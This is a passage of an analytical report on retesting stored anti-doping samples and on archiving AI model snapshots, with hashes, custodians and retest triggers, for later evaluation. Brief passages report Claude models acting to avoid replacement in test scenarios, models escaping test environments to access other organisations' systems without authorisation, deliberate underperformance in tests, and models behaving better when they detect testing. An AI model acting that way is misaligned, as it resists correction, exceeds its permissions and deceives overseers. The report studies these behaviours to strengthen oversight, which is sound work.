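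Copying records costs little compared with moving urine, and would have helped most in Moscow. The copies must include the raw data from the instruments, because reported results can be false. WADA's own database already held a duplicate of the Moscow laboratory's reported results, but the laboratory had falsely reported the saved samples as negative. A laboratory could also send WADA a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing the file would change the code and reveal the tampering, but only a full copy could restore what was lost. In 2017 WADA had a copy of part of the data only because a whistleblower had taken the risk of providing it.

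The disguised samples that WADA uses to check laboratories would probably not have exposed the scheme. The Moscow laboratory asked for an athlete's name before it hid a result, and a disguised sample would not have belonged to anyone the ministry wanted to protect. A laboratory that hides results only for selected athletes can therefore pass every proficiency test.

When safeguards fail, the missing evidence puts someone at a disadvantage. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA wanted to admit Russian athletes to major events only if they could show that nobody had manipulated the data on their samples, among other conditions. CAS instead let any Russian athlete who was not suspended compete as a neutral. This was fairer to athletes who had no part in the tampering, but it meant that an athlete could benefit if investigators were unable to recover deleted data.

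## Estimating whether later detection deters

Retests have exposed many athletes who passed their first test. In its *Sample reanalysis report LONDON 2012* (2022), the ITA also credits retests with an "additional layer of deterrence". Deterrence is harder to establish, because nobody can count the athletes who considered doping and decided against it. In theory, a retest can deter athletes who believe it might catch them and who care about losses several years away. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, a computer simulation and trends that have several possible causes.

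### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that an athlete compares the gain from doping, G, with the loss that follows a positive test, L. The athlete dopes if:

G > [p1 + (1 − p1) × p2 × d^t] × L

Here p1 is the chance that the first test catches the athlete, and p2 is the chance that a retest t years later catches an athlete the first test missed. The discount factor d measures the athlete's patience. An athlete with a d of 0.9 treats a loss next year as 90 per cent as bad as the same loss today.

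The part in square brackets is the effective risk. If p1 is 0.02, p2 is 0.06, d is 0.9 and t is 7, it equals:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 × 0.9^7 = 0.048

Without retests, the effective risk would be 0.02, and doping would be worthwhile unless the loss was at least 50 times the gain. With retests, a loss about 21 times the gain would deter the athlete. The numbers are invented, but they show that an archive could more than double the effective risk even for an athlete who discounts the later loss by half.

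The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Effective risk |
|---|---|
| No retests | 0.020 |
| Original example | 0.048 |
| Retest after 2 years, with the same chance of detection | 0.068 |
| Retest after 10 years, with the same chance of detection | 0.041 |
| Less patient athlete (d = 0.7) | 0.025 |
| Later loss only 30 per cent as large as an immediate one | 0.028 |

Retests add almost no deterrence for an impatient athlete. The last row is for an athlete who will have retired by the time of the retest, when a ban does little harm. An athlete in a final season also has less to fear from an immediate ban, so ordinary tests are a weaker deterrent too. A ban would still threaten the careers of athletes who hope to become coaches.

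Testers who wait another year therefore strengthen deterrence only if the rise in p2 more than offsets the athlete's discounting. If d is 0.9, p2 must rise by more than 11 per cent, from 0.06 to about 0.067. If d is 0.7, it must rise by more than 43 per cent.

Athletes who dope for several seasons leave several samples in storage. With the original numbers, testers would have a 34 per cent chance of eventually catching someone who doped for five seasons, compared with 10 per cent without retests. This calculation ignores discounting and treats each season as independent, but an athlete who used the same undetectable drug throughout might escape every time.

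*The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement* (Goetsch and Salzmann, 2018) analyses a theoretical model in which an anti-doping agency can store samples and retest them later. In the model, storage reduces how heavily athletes dope, and one mix of storing and retesting reduces it most. Above a certain budget, the agency starts to spend its money inefficiently. Goetsch and Salzmann (2019) added competition between two athletes. This affects the athletes' decisions, but the size of the prize does not change the agency's best strategy.

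### Tests that athletes cannot predict

Athletes can time their last dose to pass a test they know about, but they can't do this for a test that scientists have yet to invent, so they have to guess p2.

For example, an athlete might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a better test for a drug will appear within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that testers would then use it on the right sample and find the drug, which gives a p2 of 0.06. After reading about retests that exposed users of a similar drug, the athlete might raise the first estimate to 60 per cent. The effective risk would then rise from 0.048 to 0.076, although the archive had not changed. Another athlete might trust a supplier who promises that the drug is untraceable. That athlete's p2 is zero, so the archive would not deter them, however good it is.

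In *Retesting the anti-doping samples*, Kuuranne and Saugy (2016) argue that deterrence depends mainly on when testers carry out retests and how well they communicate the results. They warn that after ten years the audience may be a new generation of athletes. They also point out that negative retests can support the results of athletes who competed clean, which gives those athletes a reason to welcome the storage of samples.

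Negative results can also reassure dopers. In 2019, Austrian and German police uncovered a blood-doping network run by a German doctor, Mark Schmidt. The foundation that then handled anti-doping for the International Cycling Union retested more than 800 blood and urine samples from 2013 to 2019. All were negative, according to L'Équipe's *Aucun positif dans les réanalyses de l'UCI* (2020), although Schmidt had admitted doping athletes since 2012. He named none of the athletes, so the foundation may have retested few samples from his clients. Still, a rider who read the news could reasonably have lowered their estimate of p2.

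Even a well-known success in retesting stored samples does not deter everyone. In 2005, the French laboratory retested urine from the 1999 Tour de France and found synthetic EPO in several samples. Kuuranne and Saugy call this one of the most spectacular uses of stored samples at the time. Yet four riders in the 2008 Tour tested positive for CERA.

### The 2025 simulation

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how retests affect doping. The WADA-funded study uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow set rules and react to one another. In the model, athletes try to earn as much as they can, and an event organiser pays prize money according to rank. An anti-doping organisation sets penalties and decides which samples to store, and a laboratory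 analyses them.

The simulation has four types of athlete, whose performance depends on fitness, long-term health and luck. Doping raises fitness sharply for a short time but gradually damages health.

| Type | Share of athletes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 40% | Weigh the costs and benefits of doping |
| Suggestible | 30% | Follow the people in their social network |
| Compliant | 20% | Refuse to dope for moral reasons |
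| Erratic | 10% | May dope by mistake |

Each period represents a year, in which athletes age and new ones replace those who retire. Athletes decide whether to dope, then compete. The organisation tests the top three and seven others chosen at random. The first test has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a doped athlete and produces no false positives. The laboratory also retests stored samples when their storage time ends. Athletes who test positive lose their results and can receive a fine and a four-period ban. The organiser redistributes their prize money, and the athletes take these experiences into the next period.

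The researchers assumed that detection methods improve. A retest catches a doped athlete 20 per cent of the time after two periods, 30 per cent after four and 40 per cent after eight. (The paper also gives a rule of ten percentage points every two periods, which would make the last figure 50 per cent.)

The simulation ran 20,000 times. The organisation stored and retested two, four, six, eight or all ten of its samples, and kept them for two, four, six or eight periods. In the baseline of four samples kept for four periods, 26.15 per cent of athletes doped and testers caught 0.95 per cent, which is close to the real share of samples with adverse findings.

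More retests and longer storage both reduced doping and increased detection, with diminishing returns. Westmattelmann and colleagues summarised the results in two equations, in which N is the number of samples retested and T is the number of periods in storage:

Percentage doped = 44.78 − 0.38√N − 0.62√T

Percentage caught = −1.09 + 0.66√N + 0.41√T

The next table applies these equations to several of the programmes they simulated.

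| Samples retested, of ten | Periods in storage | Athletes who dope | Athletes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 41.8% | 2.2% |

Moving from the smallest programme to the largest makes detection about five times as common but reduces doping by only 1.5 percentage points. The effect on doping is statistically significant, but with 20,000 runs even a tiny effect can be. Storing samples for longer reduces doping more than adding retests does, although adding retests increases detection more.

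The figures for doping are also inconsistent. For the baseline programme, the equation predicts that 42.8 per cent of athletes dope, but the simulation produced 26.15 per cent. The paper reports that storage and retesting explain 9.5 per cent of the variation in doping between runs, but the other statistics in the same table imply about 0.9 per cent. The equation for detection has neither problem. If only the constant in the doping equation is wrong, the fall of 1.5 points is still correct, but readers can't tell where the error is.

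The paper treats the constant, 44.78 per cent, as the share of athletes who would dope without retests. But the researchers did not simulate a programme without retests, since the smallest one retested two samples. Reading the constant in the detection equation the same way would mean that testers caught a negative number of athletes.

### Which assumptions produce the result

Westmattelmann and colleagues conclude that the greater certainty of detection outweighs the drawback of slower punishment. That conclusion depends on how fast tests improve and how patient athletes are. The simple formula gives a rough estimate of the weight an athlete would put on a retest: the simulation's chance of detection on the retest multiplied by the discount for delay.

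| Periods in storage | Chance of detection | Weight if d = 0.9 | Weight if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Longer storage weakens deterrence for the less patient athlete, even though the test keeps improving, while storing samples for four periods deters the more patient athlete better than storing them for eight. This calculation leaves out much of the simulation, but it shows that a modest change in patience can reverse the conclusion.

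The deterrent effect of retests also depends on the mix of athletes. Retests cannot deter the compliant athletes, who never dope, or the erratic ones, who dope by accident, so only the other 70 per cent can respond.

The researchers acknowledge several other simplifications. Real organisations target athletes they suspect, whereas the simulated one chooses most of the athletes it tests at random. The simulation also leaves out whistleblowers, education and false positives, and its athletes keep the same type throughout, while real people's motives are mixed and can change. The researchers had no long-term data linking storage policies to later violations, so they could not check the predicted effect. They advise readers not to treat the results as empirical evidence.

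They checked that the simulation's baseline share of doped athletes, 26 per cent, was plausible, but the test was easy to pass because published estimates vary so widely. Estimates range from 0 to 66.7 per cent in studies based on athletes' own reports, and from 0 to 48 per cent in studies based on biological markers. Most lie between 5 and 18 per cent, well below the simulation's figure.

### What athletes say about deterrence

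In a survey published in 2018 that Westmattelmann and colleagues cite, 146 elite German cyclists and track and field athletes rated retests as only moderately effective. They stressed that a medal ceremony and the attention after a victory cannot be fully restored years later. Their answers partly reflect how well retests repair the harm to clean athletes, rather than how well they deter dopers.

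Studies of athletes who have doped give mixed results. Kirby et al. and Engelberg et al. found that they described guilt or shame as a stronger deterrent than tests and sanctions. These athletes are not typical, because testing had already failed to deter them. Shame may also depend partly on detection, because a retest can publicly disgrace a retired athlete for whom a ban would make no difference.

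*The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024) reports that athletes whom testers visit regularly are more likely to feel deterred, and that athletes who doubt tests can detect doping feel less deterred. Lauritzen and Solheim, who work for Norway's anti-doping agency, cite an estimate that athletes must see at least a 30 per cent chance of punishment before the threat becomes credible. The threshold probably varies, since athletes have different amounts to gain and lose. But the estimate suggests that an effective risk of 0.048, or 4.8 per cent, would deter few people, even though it is more than double the risk without retests.

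Research on ordinary crime raises a similar doubt. In the formula, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but criminologists have generally found better evidence that the certainty of punishment deters than that its severity does. If athletes resemble other offenders, a longer ban would not make up for a small chance of detection. The evidence on the speed of punishment is thinner. Lauritzen and Solheim argue that punishment should follow quickly so that offenders connect it with what they did, which a retest after seven years can hardly achieve.

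### Detection rates and the prevalence of doping

Researchers can compare how often tests lead to violations with how many athletes are thought to dope. Lauritzen and Solheim report that 1,640,999 samples between 2013 and 2019 led to 10,759 violations, a rate of 0.66 per cent. If 10 per cent of athletes doped and testers chose samples at random, about 6.6 per cent of the samples from doped athletes would have led to a violation. The figure would be about 13 per cent if 5 per cent of athletes doped, and about 4 per cent if 18 per cent did.

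These calculations are rough, because testers target athletes who are more likely to dope and some violations are accidental. Athletes who give several samples a year also face a higher risk of being caught than a single test suggests. Even so, a doped athlete would usually be right to expect a negative result from any one test. Retests could therefore add to the risk of being caught, but this does not establish that athletes notice the increase.

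A low detection rate can mean that few athletes dope or that tests miss most of those who do. The number of samples rose by 35 per cent between 2012 and 2019, while adverse findings rose by only 6 per cent. Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that more testing may have deterred more athletes. But the same pattern would appear if organisations had used the extra tests on low-risk athletes, or if dopers had switched to drugs that were harder to detect.

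Weightlifting has the same problem on a smaller scale. The International Weightlifting Federation (IWF, 2026) reports 28 adverse findings in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, although it tested slightly more lifters in 2025 than in 2024. Retests of Olympic samples had affected this sport most, so the fall might reflect deterrence. The IWF suggests better targeting, more education and stricter requirements for national federations as causes, and does not mention retests.

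### Whether athletes give up a drug after a better test

If better tests deter doping, athletes should stop using a drug once they learn that laboratories can detect it for longer. The number of positive tests is a poor measure of deterrence because it depends on both how many athletes use the drug and what share of them the test catches. If a new method catches five times the share of users that the old one did, and half of all users give up the drug, positives still rise by 150 per cent.

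Findings of the steroid metandienone rose after scientists in Cologne identified a long-term metabolite that they could detect for up to 19 days after a single 5-milligram dose. According to Kuuranne and Saugy, laboratories reported 12 to 15 findings a year from 2003 to 2005 and 68 in 2006, from a similar number of samples of similar origin. The rise shows how much use the old test had missed, but it can't show how many athletes stopped using the drug afterwards.

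Some athletes certainly kept using these drugs after the tests improved. Metandienone accounted for five of the eleven adverse findings from the Rio retests, ten years after that jump, and athletes still test positive for CERA. The improved tests may still have deterred others who would otherwise have used these drugs.

### What the Rio positives show

Athletes at Rio had good reason to know about retests, because the IOC had already retested samples from three earlier Games. The eleven adverse findings therefore suggest that an established archive does not deter everyone. A few may have come from accidental exposure, but most involved steroids banned for decades.

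The weightlifter Aurimas Didzbalis, who won bronze in Rio, had already tested positive before the London Games. He tested positive again at the 2017 world championships, the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. If he doped deliberately each time, neither his earlier positive test nor the threat of a retest deterred him.

A late sanction may also have little effect on the athlete. The wrestler Soslan Daurov lost only his 15th place in Rio, more than ten years after he gave his sample. According to the ITA, the wrestling federation still had to decide on any further consequences.

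After announcing most of these findings, the ITA (2026) said that athletes who dope "should never feel safe". Retests give them a reason to worry, but the Rio findings identify only athletes who doped anyway. The findings would look the same whether the archive had deterred no one or several hundred athletes.

Retesting has been shown to detect doping and plausibly deters it too, but nobody has measured the deterrent effect. To help measure it, an organisation could pick stored samples at random from the years before and after it publicised a set of retests, and analyse them all with the same method. Using the same method would rule out a change in the test as the cause of any fall in positives. The organisation would still have to rule out other causes, such as new education programmes, and look for substitute drugs in case athletes had switched instead of stopping.

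## Archiving AI models for later testing

An AI developer can store a model and test it again years later with methods that did not exist at its release. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit on a few hard disks even for a very large model. The software and settings used to run the model are easier to lose, and protecting the archive from thieves costs more than the disks. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights. The retention rules in the EU's code of practice and in two American state laws cover records about models, not the models themselves.

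### What a model snapshot must contain

An archive may have to answer two questions. One is what the model could do with the best elicitation, which requires the weights and as few safeguards as possible. The other is what a member of the public could have obtained from the product on a particular date, which requires everything that stood between the user and the weights. A snapshot that can answer both contains these items:

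| Item | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in the numerical format the developer used | Hold what the model learned in training | There is nothing to test, and a compressed copy may score differently |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces the model reads | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Inference code and its software libraries | Run the model and lay out conversations in the format it expects | Engineers have to rebuild the code, and small mistakes lower the score |
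| Settings | Control randomness and the length of reasoning and answers | A model with less room to reason looks weaker than it was |
| System prompts | Give the model the developer's standing instructions | The model may refuse or accept different requests |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs, for example | The model seems unable to do things it once did |
| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Testers can't tell what users could obtain |
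| The version with the fewest safeguards | Answers requests that the public version refuses | Refusals hide what the model knows |
| Original tests, results and elicitation methods | Provide a baseline | Testers can't check that the snapshot still works properly |
| Cryptographic hash, fixed at release | Identifies the exact files | Nobody can prove that the files are the originals |

Developers often offer several versions of a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, treats versions with different tools or safeguards as parts of one model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An archive needs at least the most capable version, the most widely used one and the one with the fewest safeguards. If the product sent some questions to a smaller model, the archive also needs that model and the program that chose which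 model to use.

For a model that used web search, the archive can store the search tool's code and a record of the pages it returned during the original tests. Testers can use this material to repeat those tests, but they can't run new searches as of that date because the archive can't store the whole internet.

A cryptographic hash is a code computed from a file that changes if the file does. The developer can hash every file in the snapshot, list the hashes, hash the list and publish that final hash on the day of release. Someone could guess a short secret text, such as a system prompt, and check the guess against its hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically signs hashes of a trained model and its training materials, so that a verifier can detect later tampering. The prototype handles only simple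 models that classify or predict from tables and images, but hashing works the same way for any file.

A hash does not prove that the files are the model the public used, since a developer could deposit a weaker one. To check, the custodian should send the same prompts to the public service and to the snapshot on release day. Model outputs are partly random, so the custodian has to compare many answers statistically. It should repeat the check on unannounced dates, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

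### Why access through the developer's interface is not enough

Most outside testers reach a closed model through its developer's programming interface (API), and lose access when the developer retires the model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping models available, which grow roughly in line with the number of models. Storing a model takes only disk space, but keeping it available to customers requires expensive chips on standby.

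Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, through the API, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to keep other models available in the same way.

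Even while access lasts, the developer can see testers' questions and can change the filters or system prompt behind the interface, which testers may not notice. Developers that sign the EU code promise not to train on material from independent evaluators' tests without permission, but secret questions are safer if they never reach the developer. A custodian with its own copy of the model can test it privately.

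### What an archive costs

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

An archive that keeps three versions of the model at three sites would need 18 terabytes. At an assumed price of 25 dollars per terabyte a month, storage would cost 5,400 dollars a year, or 54,000 dollars over ten years. A security engineer paid 250,000 dollars a year would cost more than the ten-year storage total within three months.

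Running the model also costs more than storing it. The weights alone would fill the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Renting 16 such chips for a week at $4 an hour each would cost nearly $11,000, about twice the yearly storage bill.

Security is the largest cost because a theft cannot be undone. A thief with the weights can copy the model indefinitely and run it without filters. Under the EU code, one kind of attacker that developers should plan for is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation. Stopping such a group takes vetted staff, guarded rooms, computers with no internet connection and a log of every access.

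Extra copies of an archived model protect against fire and deletion but give thieves more targets. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 10 per cent with one site and 26 per cent with three. Encrypting the backup copies and keeping the keys elsewhere removes much of this added risk.

Protecting an archived model can become cheaper as the model ages. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. An archive could adopt a similar rule, but cautiously, since comparing capabilities depends on today's tests and the archive exists because those tests may have missed something.

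Retesting an archived model also carries risks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Testers should therefore run archived models offline, using recorded web pages for tests that require search.

### Who should hold the snapshot

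| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates no new copy for thieves to target, and its staff know how to run the model | Can alter or delete evidence against itself |
| Government institute | Does not depend on the developer, and can run secret tests | Needs lasting funds and strong security, and foreign developers may refuse to deposit models |
| Auditor | Can apply the same tests to several developers | Usually depends on the developer for its fees |
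| Developer, with a hash lodged elsewhere | Cannot alter the files unnoticed | Can still delete them or refuse access |

A developer that holds the only copy of an archived model is in the same position as the Moscow laboratory, where people with an interest in the result controlled the data. Every developer that archives a model should at least lodge a hash of it with an outside party, which is the easiest improvement.

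The outside body can also check that the developer still has the files. The developer divides the snapshot into small blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the outside body verify any block against the final code without seeing the others. If 1 per cent of the blocks were missing, a request for 300 blocks chosen at random would expose the loss with a probability of:

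1 − 0.99^300 = 95 per cent

With blocks of one megabyte, the developer would reveal only 0.015 per cent of a 2-terabyte model, which is useless to a thief.

These checks can't stop a developer from deleting everything the day before a retest. For the most dangerous models, a government institute could hold an encrypted copy, with the key divided among the institute, the developer and an auditor so that any two of them can unlock it. The institute and the auditor could then run a retest without the developer's consent, but the institute couldn't use the model on its own. For less dangerous models, a contract or law could treat failure to produce the snapshot as a breach in itself.

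The agreement should also specify who takes over if the custodian closes. Anthropic has promised to keep its weights for at least the lifetime of the company, but the promise doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards.

### When to retest a model

The EU code already contains a workable list of triggers. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks from its model are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation. The examples include:

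- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- a change in the model's abilities, for instance because it has new tools or more computing power to reason with;
- a major improvement in evaluation methods.

An archive could use the same triggers and add two more. Evidence that a related model deliberately underperformed in tests should prompt a retest, because the archived model may have done so too. The custodian should also choose some snapshots for retesting at random, so that a developer can't assume an uncontroversial model won't be retested.

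The code's monitoring duties end when the developer withdraws the model from the market, but a retired model can still affect current decisions. The code allows less scrutiny for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe. If a retest finds that the reference model had a dangerous ability, every decision that relied on the comparison should be reviewed. Reference models should therefore be retested early, after models that people still use or can download.

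The IOC saved urine samples for better detection methods, but the custodian of an AI model archive does not need to hold snapshots back because retesting does not use them up. Test questions that the models have not seen are scarcer, so the custodian should run each new set on the whole archive before anyone publishes the questions.

### Telling a better test from a changed model

Retesting an archived model may produce a worrying result because the new test is better, because testers have learned to elicit more from models, or because the copy they ran differs from the one the public used. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

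In the following invented example, a model answers 200 questions about laboratory work, and trained biologists take the same tests for comparison.

| Run | Test | Elicitation | Model's score | Biologists' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Original | Original | 40% | 50% |
| Retest 1 | Original | Original | 42% | 50% |
| Retest 2 | Original | New | 62% | 50% |
| Retest 3 | New | Original | 45% | 30% |
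| Retest 4 | New | New | 58% | 30% |

Retest 1 checks the snapshot. With 200 questions, chance can move a score of 40 per cent by about 7 percentage points either way, so 42 per cent is within the expected range. A score of 25 per cent would have meant something was wrong. If the hash still matched, the testers would suspect the chips, the software or how they had set it up.

In this example, the original assessment was wrong for two separate reasons. In retest 2, better elicitation alone lifts the model above the biologists. In retest 3, the better test changes the conclusion even with the original elicitation. The model's 45 per cent on the new test can't be compared directly with its 42 per cent on the old one, because the new questions are harder, so each score has to be compared with the biologists' scores on the same test.

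Further training makes the results harder to interpret, because it can give the model a new ability as well as bring out one it already had. One control is to give the same training to an older model that clearly lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably gave the ability to both.

New tools raise a similar problem, because a model from 2024 with access to today's web can find answers that nobody had published in 2024. Testers should use the old tools to judge whether the release decision was sound, and the best current ones to find out what a stolen or downloaded copy could do now.

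### Older models measured with newer tests

Researchers have already measured old models with new tests, mostly to track progress in general ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They included models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. They could not have found this from the scores reported at each model's release, because developers had used different tests over the years.

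What METR could measure depended on which models it could access. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, so anyone could still run it. But OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 from its API, so METR used a later replacement, davinci-002. With a snapshot of the original GPT-3, METR would not have needed a substitute.

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set, switched testing software and re-estimated models' time horizons. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131. The old models had not changed, so a substantial part of an apparent trend can depend on which tasks testers choose and how they run them.

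The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, places models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. It uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, the index can compare A with C through B. Epoch AI used the index to conclude that progress among the leading models sped up in 2024. The comparison is weak where few models have taken both old and new tests, and running archived models could supply the missing scores.

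Both projects measure broad ability. They do not establish whether a particular old model could have helped someone grow a virus, or how often tests at release have missed such abilities.

### Checking how a model was trained

Stored weights can also help an inspector check how a developer trained a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data. It works in four steps:

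1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally records the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and match the recorded weights to a transcript.
4. The inspectors and the developer check that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights.

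Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors did not know about. The recorded weights could stay in hashed form, which would protect trade secrets. Shavit presented the system as a set of open problems. The system would miss small training runs, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. It also could not stop anyone from copying a forbidden model.

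Later work has developed parts of this plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that recording weights on chips is one to five years away. It also proposes re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, which could verify almost any property of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says cryptographic proofs of training still need research and development.

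Several 2026 designs rely on random checks. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model divides the run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and commits to them with a Merkle tree. A random draw made after the commitment decides which segments a verifier will re-run. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar method for customers who hire someone else to train a model. The provider is paid only if every sampled part passes.

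Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but often miss brief cheating. If a developer had faked 5 per cent of the segments, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. If it had faked one segment in a thousand, the chance would be only 6 per cent, so a short burst of training on dangerous material could go undetected.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses whether the final weights came from the recorded run, which matters more to an archive. Its verifier calculates a code from the weights and looks for the same code in a signed record of the training. A custodian could use this to detect whether a developer had deposited a different model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, as raw evidence for later checks.

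Storage becomes expensive if an archive keeps enough to re-run the training. Each intermediate copy must include the training algorithm's working values, which typically raise the total from 2 bytes per weight to about 14. A thousand copies of a trillion-weight model would fill 14,000 terabytes and cost $350,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. *SciCheck* avoids this expense by deleting the segments that the draw did not select, but an inspector with a new suspicion five years later could not examine them. Most archives should keep the final model, the signed record and a small random selection of intermediate copies.

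### What developers and laws preserve now

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every later model that it uses significantly inside the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can archive a copy, though usually without the filters and tools of the developer's own product.

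Anthropic's reasons for its commitment were research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and safety, rather than auditing. The safety concern arose because some Claude models, in fictional test scenarios, had behaved badly to avoid being replaced. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the record. It has not promised to preserve the tokenizer, inference code or filters, to store hashes elsewhere, or to let outsiders run retests. The commitment also does not clearly cover versions with fewer safeguards that Anthropic makes only for testing.

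The legal duties to retain material concern documents.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures | At least 10 years after the model enters the market |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
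| EU code, Transparency chapter | Documentation of the model, including its training process, data and computing power | 10 years after the model enters the market |
| California's SB 53 | The full version of information blacked out in published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California | 5 years |

The law firm Freshfields describes the documents in the third row. They apply to general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those that pose a "systemic risk". The chapter's records would help with a retest, because the Model Report must include the system prompt, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the code expects some developers to delete their weights, since its security commitment lasts until they publish or securely delete them. According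 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to a model, but requesting access is of no use if the weights have been deleted.

California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) and New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) contain almost identical retention clauses. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Both require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but that does not require them to keep the weights. An earlier version of New York's law, also published by the New York State Senate, required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The amended clause sets a flat five years,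 so the obligation could end while people are still using the model.

New York's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is uncertain whether that power includes requiring model snapshots.

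The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee. None of these four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes keeping old models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

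The companies also aim to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require them to save a complete snapshot of each new model at release and give the auditor a hash of it. An auditor hired after release can still preserve the model, but can't prove from a new hash alone that the files are the ones the public used.

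## Judging where the comparison with sport fails

### Who has compared AI testing with anti-doping

Published comparisons between AI testing and anti-doping are rare and brief. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) invited people to study safety standards in other industries to inform the writing of AI standards. Karnofsky was especially interested in adversarial auditing, but warned that no other field would be a perfect analogy. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) links to dozens of the resulting studies, including one on doping controls in boxing.

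Computer scientists have borrowed the term "doped" from sport to describe programs with hidden functions that work against their users' interests. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) cites earlier research on "doping tests" for software-controlled machines. The standard example of doped software is in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which switched to a low-emission mode when they detected a test. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares a model that behaves better in tests to those cars.

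The Volkswagen case resembles stored samples in one respect, because the cars stayed on the road and anyone could test them again by another method. It has no equivalent of anti-doping's confidential laboratory methods or common tribunal. There seems to be no point-by-point comparison of capability tests with anti-doping, so the differences and replies below are original analysis except where a source is named.

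### A hazard may break no rule

A doping test checks for a breach of a published rule, whereas a capability test measures a hazard that the developer may have created without breaking any rule. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps people make vaccines as well as weapons. A retest that finds a dangerous ability therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone did wrong.

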